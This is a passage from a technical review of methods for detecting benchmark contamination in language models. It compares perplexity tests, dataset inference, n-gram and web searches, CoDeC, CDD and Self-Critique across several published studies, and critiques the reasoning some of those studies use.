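Maini and colleagues propose a method that avoids time shift by taking the unseen text from the same distribution as the suspect text. The two sets must differ only by chance, except that the model may have trained on one of them. Their example is an author who suspects that a developer trained a model on a published book and still has unpublished drafts of the same chapters.

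Dataset inference, as they call it, has four steps:

1. The tester divides the suspect texts and the unseen texts into two halves each, A and B.
2. The tester runs 52 detectors, including perplexity and Min-K% Prob, on every text in the A halves.
3. A linear regression learns which combination of these scores best separates the suspect texts from the unseen ones.
4. The tester applies that combination to the B halves and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts score more like training data than the unseen texts do.

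The B halves matter because a regression can always find some accidental difference between the A halves, and such differences should not recur in new texts. If the model never trained on the suspect set, the B halves should differ only by chance.

Maini and colleagues tested this method on 20 parts of the Pile, with 1,000 texts from each set. It distinguished training text from held-out text in all 20 at a lenient significance threshold of 0.1, and many of the p-values were far smaller. It gave no false alarms when they compared two held-out sets. A tester can therefore detect exposure in a large group of texts, even where perplexity alone misses it.

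The method needs unseen text that has always been private, so it cannot be used on most existing benchmarks. An outsider cannot find private Wikipedia articles from 2018, for example. The creators of a new benchmark could prepare for the method by writing 2,000 questions and publishing a random 1,000. The private half would be a clean baseline of the same age, style and difficulty. Writing the baseline questions years later would reintroduce time shift.

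### What memorisation would leave unknown

Even if a model has memorised part of a benchmark, Li's score does not identify which examples leaked. The perplexities of individual examples would not help much either, because ranking ordinary training text by perplexity mostly sorts it by how easy it is to predict. Small edits can also hide the fact that a model has seen a text. Duan and colleagues took Wikipedia texts that the model had seen and replaced 5% of the tokens with similar ones. At a threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts, a detector based on the model's loss flagged only 2.3% of the edited texts.

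The perplexity score doesn't show whether the answers leaked. Li measured only the passages of the reading benchmarks, and a short answer would barely affect the average even if it were included. A tester could measure the answer tokens separately, but a capable model may give a correct answer a high probability because it worked the answer out, without having seen it in training.

Low perplexity also doesn't show how much contamination raised a model's score. Li and colleagues' compression paper cites accuracy gains of 7% to 14% on benchmarks such as MMLU, even when only the questions had leaked, whereas GPT-3 gained little or nothing on SQuAD v2 and BoolQ. Even when perplexity suggests no contamination, the score may still be artificially high because, as Fu and colleagues point out, a model can learn a benchmark's general patterns without memorising individual examples.

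## How the test compares with other contamination detectors

Contamination detectors differ mainly in the access they need. N-gram search needs the training data, while some newer methods need only a model's answers.

| Detector | Access needed | Signal | Unit judged | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | Training data | Text shared with the training data | One example | Misses paraphrases |
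| Web search | Search engine and web archive | A close copy online | One example | The copy may not have reached the training data |
| Li's perplexity test | Token probabilities | Perplexity closer to older text than to newer text | Whole benchmark | Time shift |
| New problems | Token probabilities | Better prediction of the benchmark than of newly generated problems | Whole benchmark | New problems may differ in difficulty |
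| Example order | Token probabilities | Higher probability for the published order than for shuffled ones | Whole benchmark | Misses examples that leaked separately |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | Lower confidence after other examples from the same benchmark | Whole benchmark | High scores after training on related data |
| CDD | Sampled answers | Nearly identical answers to the same question | One example | Misses contamination without verbatim recall |

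### Searching the training data or the web

N-gram search is the most direct method, but the result depends on how the searcher counts matches. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh and colleagues compared four ways of counting on 13 benchmarks and seven LLaMA and Pythia models. They judged each by its estimated performance gain, the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the unflagged examples. A good way of counting should flag the examples on which contamination helped the model.

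Counting only the longest match worked best. Suppose a 100-token question contains five eight-token stock phrases, each found on a different, unrelated web page. A rule that adds up the matches scores the question as 40% contaminated, even though no page contains the question. Counting only the longest match gives 8%. Singh and colleagues also found that rules missed contamination if they required matches longer than eight tokens or ignored strings that occurred only once in the training data. They concluded that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination. However, a rule that happened to flag easier questions would also show a gain.

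They dismiss detectors that do not search the training data as ineffective, citing Duan and colleagues. Those experiments don't support so broad a claim, because they classified single texts. Dataset inference did detect training data on Pythia models when it pooled many texts.

Li's own next step was to look for benchmark questions on the web. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, checked six multiple-choice benchmarks against Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that made up over 80% of the training data of GPT-3 and LLaMA. The archive grows by about 20 terabytes a month, too much to search in full, so they worked in steps:

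1. They joined each question to its correct answer and searched for the result with Bing.
2. They compared the query with the pages Bing returned, using a word-overlap score that tolerates small changes in wording but penalises changes in order. A score above 0.75 counted as a match.
3. They checked whether Common Crawl had archived the matching page, which required only its index of web addresses.

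The share of examples found online ranged from 1.1% for Winogrande, whose creators wrote the questions from scratch, to 45.8% for C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions. For MMLU it was 29.1%, and most of those questions appeared with their answers. This weakens the explanation in Li's perplexity paper that exam questions were missing from the training data because they were in PDF files, since students and teachers also post and discuss such questions on ordinary web pages.

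Li and colleagues then compared models' accuracy on the clean and contaminated examples. Accuracy was up to 14% higher on the contaminated examples in C-Eval and up to 7% higher in HellaSwag, but it was not consistently higher in MMLU. Li's later compression paper apparently cites these figures for "benchmarks such as MMLU", which seems to be the wrong benchmark.

Searching Common Crawl for copies of a benchmark works for closed models because it does not use the model. But it shows only that a copy was available. Developers discard much of Common Crawl before training, and they may have discarded the copy too. For models with undisclosed training dates, Li and colleagues searched everything from 2017 to the release date.

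### Access to token probabilities

Perplexity is calculated from token probabilities, which testers can compute for any model with published weights, but commercial models are harder to test. *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives ChatGPT and GPT-4 as examples of models whose output probabilities may be unavailable.

Partial access to token probabilities is often not enough for the perplexity test. Many APIs return probabilities only for the few most likely tokens at each step, according to *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A surprising word in a benchmark passage will be missing from that list, and surprising words contribute the most bits to the average. An API that gives probabilities only for the model's output does not help either, because the benchmark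 text is input.

### Alternatives that use token probabilities

A tester can replace Li's clean baseline with newly generated problems. In 2023 the developers of Skywork, a Chinese and English language model, did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. If a model predicts the real test questions much better than new ones in the same style, it has probably trained on the real ones. School arithmetic changes less from year to year than news does, so time shift should matter less. But the new problems may be worded more or less predictably than the originals, which would bias the comparison as time shift does.

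Yonatan Oren and colleagues (2023) compare the probability a model gives a benchmark's examples in their published order with the probability it gives them in shuffled orders, so they need no second set of texts. A model that trained on the benchmark file may have learned the order of its examples. If the model never saw the file and the published order is arbitrary, that order should be no more likely than any shuffled one to get the highest probability. With 99 shuffles, the published order would then have a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first.

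The order test therefore has a known false alarm rate, which Li's test lacks. The texts that the order test compares differ only in their order, so neither time shift nor difficulty can produce a false result. However, the test can detect only leaks that preserve the order, so it would miss a model that learned SQuAD's passages from separate Wikipedia articles.

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, also uses each text as its own baseline. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) measure the average log-probability of a benchmark example, first alone and then after another example from the same benchmark. The added example usually improves the model's predictions by showing the subject and format, but if the model was trained on the benchmark, it adds little and may disrupt a memorised sequence. The CoDeC score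 is the percentage of examples that the model predicts less well with the added context. About 100 examples are enough for a stable score.

Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign of contamination. They recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark because, although most unseen datasets score below 20%, some reach 60%.

A high score does not prove that the test examples leaked. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on part of MMLU, the score also became high for MMLU questions the model had not seen. Training on a benchmark's official practice questions, which is usually legitimate, could have the same effect.

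CoDeC's results for OLMo, an open model with published training checkpoints, suggest that CoDeC mainly measures familiarity with a kind of text. Scores for OLMo's training datasets had risen close to their final values by step 10,000 of 477,000, about 2% of the way through training. At that point, the model had probably not yet processed most of the texts that CoDeC tested.

### Detecting contamination from answers alone

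CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution) doesn't need token probabilities. A model that has memorised an answer should keep giving nearly the same one, even when the tester adds randomness to its choice of tokens. Dong and colleagues first have the model generate an answer by choosing the most likely token each time. They then sample more answers with randomness and count how many differ from the first by at most 5% of the tokens. If more than 1% of the samples are that close, they classify the example as leaked, so one close sample out of 50 is enough.

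The reasoning depends on how confident the model would be if it had not seen the task. If each token in the first answer has a probability of 0.95, the model has only a 0.6% chance of repeating a 100-token answer exactly. At 0.99 per token, the chance is 37%. A capable model could be that confident about a routine programming task it had not seen, so repeated answers are better evidence of memorisation on tasks with many acceptable solutions.

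### Perplexity against CDD

*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) compared CDD with perplexity and Min-K% Prob on models whose contamination was known. Sela fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters on GSM8K, HumanEval (programming) and MATH (competition mathematics). Some test examples appeared in the fine-tuning data once, five times or ten times, and others not at all. Sela either updated all the model's parameters or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. LoRA's rank determines the number of added parameters. For the largest model, rank 8 added 0.2% of the original number and rank 256 added about 6%.

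The table gives the accuracy of each detector for the largest model on GSM8K after three passes over the fine-tuning data. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Fine-tuning | Copies of each leaked example | Perplexity | Min-K% Prob | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
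| All parameters | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All parameters | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Across all three benchmarks, perplexity scored above 0.55 in 26 of 27 conditions, Min-K% Prob in 25 and CDD in seven. CDD worked only when the model had started to reproduce its training text. After rank-8 fine-tuning on ten copies, the model answered 42 and 38 in separate attempts at a question about a girl's crayons. The correct answer was 29. After full fine-tuning, it repeated the reference solution almost word for word.

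The counts somewhat overstate perplexity's performance because Sela chose the threshold that best separated the examples under test. Even a useless detector can look better than chance with a threshold fitted this way. By a rough calculation, it would average about 0.54 on GSM8K's 200 examples and 0.57 on HumanEval's 64. About 21 of perplexity's 27 results are unlikely to be due to chance. CDD gained little from the fitted threshold because most of its scores were exactly zero. Perplexity still has a clear advantage, but in practice a tester would have no labelled examples for setting the threshold.

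Sela credits the perplexity method to Li but does not use Li's two baselines, and classifies single examples instead of a whole benchmark. The experiment shows that perplexity is informative about this kind of contamination, but it does not test Li's procedure for interpreting perplexity.

Dong and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. On 2,224 detection tasks, CDD had an AUC of 0.761 for code and 0.846 for reasoning, while perplexity, which they also credit to Li, had 0.491 and 0.699. Sela attributes CDD's better performance in that study to model size. Larger models can memorise more because LoRA at rank 8 trains about 4 million parameters in the 7-billion-parameter models that Dong and colleagues used, but only 98,000 in the smallest Pythia model.

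One likely reason perplexity did so badly is that Dong and colleagues pooled examples from different models, learning rates and mixtures of training data. A strong model may have lower perplexity on an unseen answer than a weak model has on a leaked one, so ranking all the examples together by perplexity mixes contamination with ability. Some of the leaked examples also had rewritten solutions, but the researchers measured perplexity on the original answer. Li's baselines would correct for differences between models, but not for rewritten text.

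### Plain loss against CoDeC

Zawalski and colleagues compared CoDeC with simpler scores on 13 open models whose training data is public. They used each method to give every dataset a single score, then measured how well the scores separated training datasets from unseen ones. CoDeC had an AUC of 99.9%. A score that adjusts for how much a standard compression program shrinks the text reached 89.6%, while Min-K% Prob reached 78.5% and plain loss 75.7%.

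The result for plain loss is only weak evidence about Li's test. Zawalski and colleagues ranked very different kinds of datasets, such as computer code, news and exam questions, by raw loss, whereas Li compares a benchmark only with text from the same source.

The comparison may also overstate CoDeC's accuracy. As in WikiMIA, the unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones, because they all appeared after the models' training data ended. CoDeC controls for a text's general difficulty by scoring the same text with and without an added example, but the example may help more when the subject or format is new to the model. A stricter test would use held-out text from the same sources and period as the training text. If CoDeC measures familiarity with a kind of text, it would probably do much worse on that test.

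### Why fine-tuning leaves a stronger signal

When Sela's fine-tuning data contained five or ten copies of each leaked example, perplexity had an accuracy of at least 0.95 after rank-256 or full fine-tuning, and of 0.56 to 0.78 after rank-8 fine-tuning. Its accuracy was close to chance on ordinary text from Pythia's original training data. The difference is probably due to the number of exposures and the amount of other data, not the training objective, since fine-tuning and pretraining both raise the probability of the training text.

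In Sela's ten-copy condition on GSM8K, the fine-tuning set contained 300 ordinary examples and ten copies of each of 100 leaked ones. The leaked examples made up 77% of the set, and the model processed each of them 30 times over three passes. Even with a single copy, it processed each one three times. In pretraining, by contrast, a benchmark is a tiny part of a huge collection, and a model may process it only once, followed by a great deal of other text. Zawalski and colleagues give single-pass training on massive corpora as a reason most earlier detectors fail.

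The design of fine-tuning experiments also makes detection easier. Sela randomly split each benchmark into leaked and unseen examples, so time shift could not affect the result.

Results on fine-tuned models are therefore a poor guide to whether perplexity can detect a benchmark in pretraining data. They are more relevant to cases where a developer copies test questions into a small fine-tuning set, which perplexity may detect even when the model cannot recite the answers.

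### After reinforcement learning

Developers now train many models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solution to a problem and gets a reward if the final answer is correct. Benchmark questions can leak at this stage too. This training changes the model's responses, but it doesn't teach the model to predict the benchmark's text, so it doesn't directly raise the probability of the question or of a reference solution.

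Tao and colleagues tested whether detectors can find contamination from reinforcement learning by putting part of each of four mathematics and logic datasets into the reinforcement-learning data of two 7-billion-parameter models. They measured perplexity on the models' own responses because the training did not target the probabilities of the questions. Perplexity's average AUC was 0.51 for Qwen2.5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek-Math, which is close to guessing. Min-K% Prob (0.49 and 0.42) and CDD (0.51 and 0.50) did no better.

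The Self-Critique method looks for a narrowing in how the model reasons. The tester asks the model for a solution and then for a different one. For each token of both solutions, the tester calculates the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the two entropy sequences are very similar, the model may be stuck on a solution path that training rewarded. Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on Qwen2.5 and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math. Using the probabilities of the three most likely tokens at each step gave almost the same result as using 50, so the method needs less access to the model than perplexity does.

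An AUC of 0.70 is still too low to identify individual leaked questions reliably. The two AIME contests in the experiment have only 30 problems each, so the results on them are also uncertain. Tao and colleagues tested whether perplexity detects examples added during reinforcement learning. They did not test whether reinforcement learning erases traces of pretraining, so earlier contamination may still affect perplexity.

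### A recent use without matched baselines

Researchers still use perplexity to argue that a new benchmark is clean. *XREPOTEST* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which models write tests for 3,642 functions from public software projects in Go, Rust, Ruby, PHP and Julia. Le and colleagues measured two code models' perplexity on the projects' existing tests, which a model could have memorised. They found averages ranging from 3.52 for Go to 32.74 for Ruby and concluded that the risk of leakage was low.

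These values do not support that conclusion, because Le and colleagues had no comparable text known to be in or absent from the models' training data. A perplexity of 3.52 could be normal for unseen Go tests, which contain a lot of standard code, or it could result from training.

The perplexities they list for three other benchmarks weaken the case. On TestGenEval, a Python benchmark that also draws on real projects, the two models scored 5.44 and 6.92. XREPOTEST's averages are higher, at 9.10 and 10.32, but only because of Ruby. Without Ruby they fall to about 4.6 and 4.7, below TestGenEval. Differences between programming languages could explain this gap, so it is not evidence of leakage either.

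Le and colleagues also point out that all the models did badly on the benchmark, which is better evidence against large-scale memorisation. The perplexity check covered only Yi-Coder and Codestral, with 9 billion and 22 billion parameters, so it cannot rule out leakage in the larger models they evaluated, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For the two smaller models, the projects' version histories could supply a clean baseline of tests that programmers added after the models' release.
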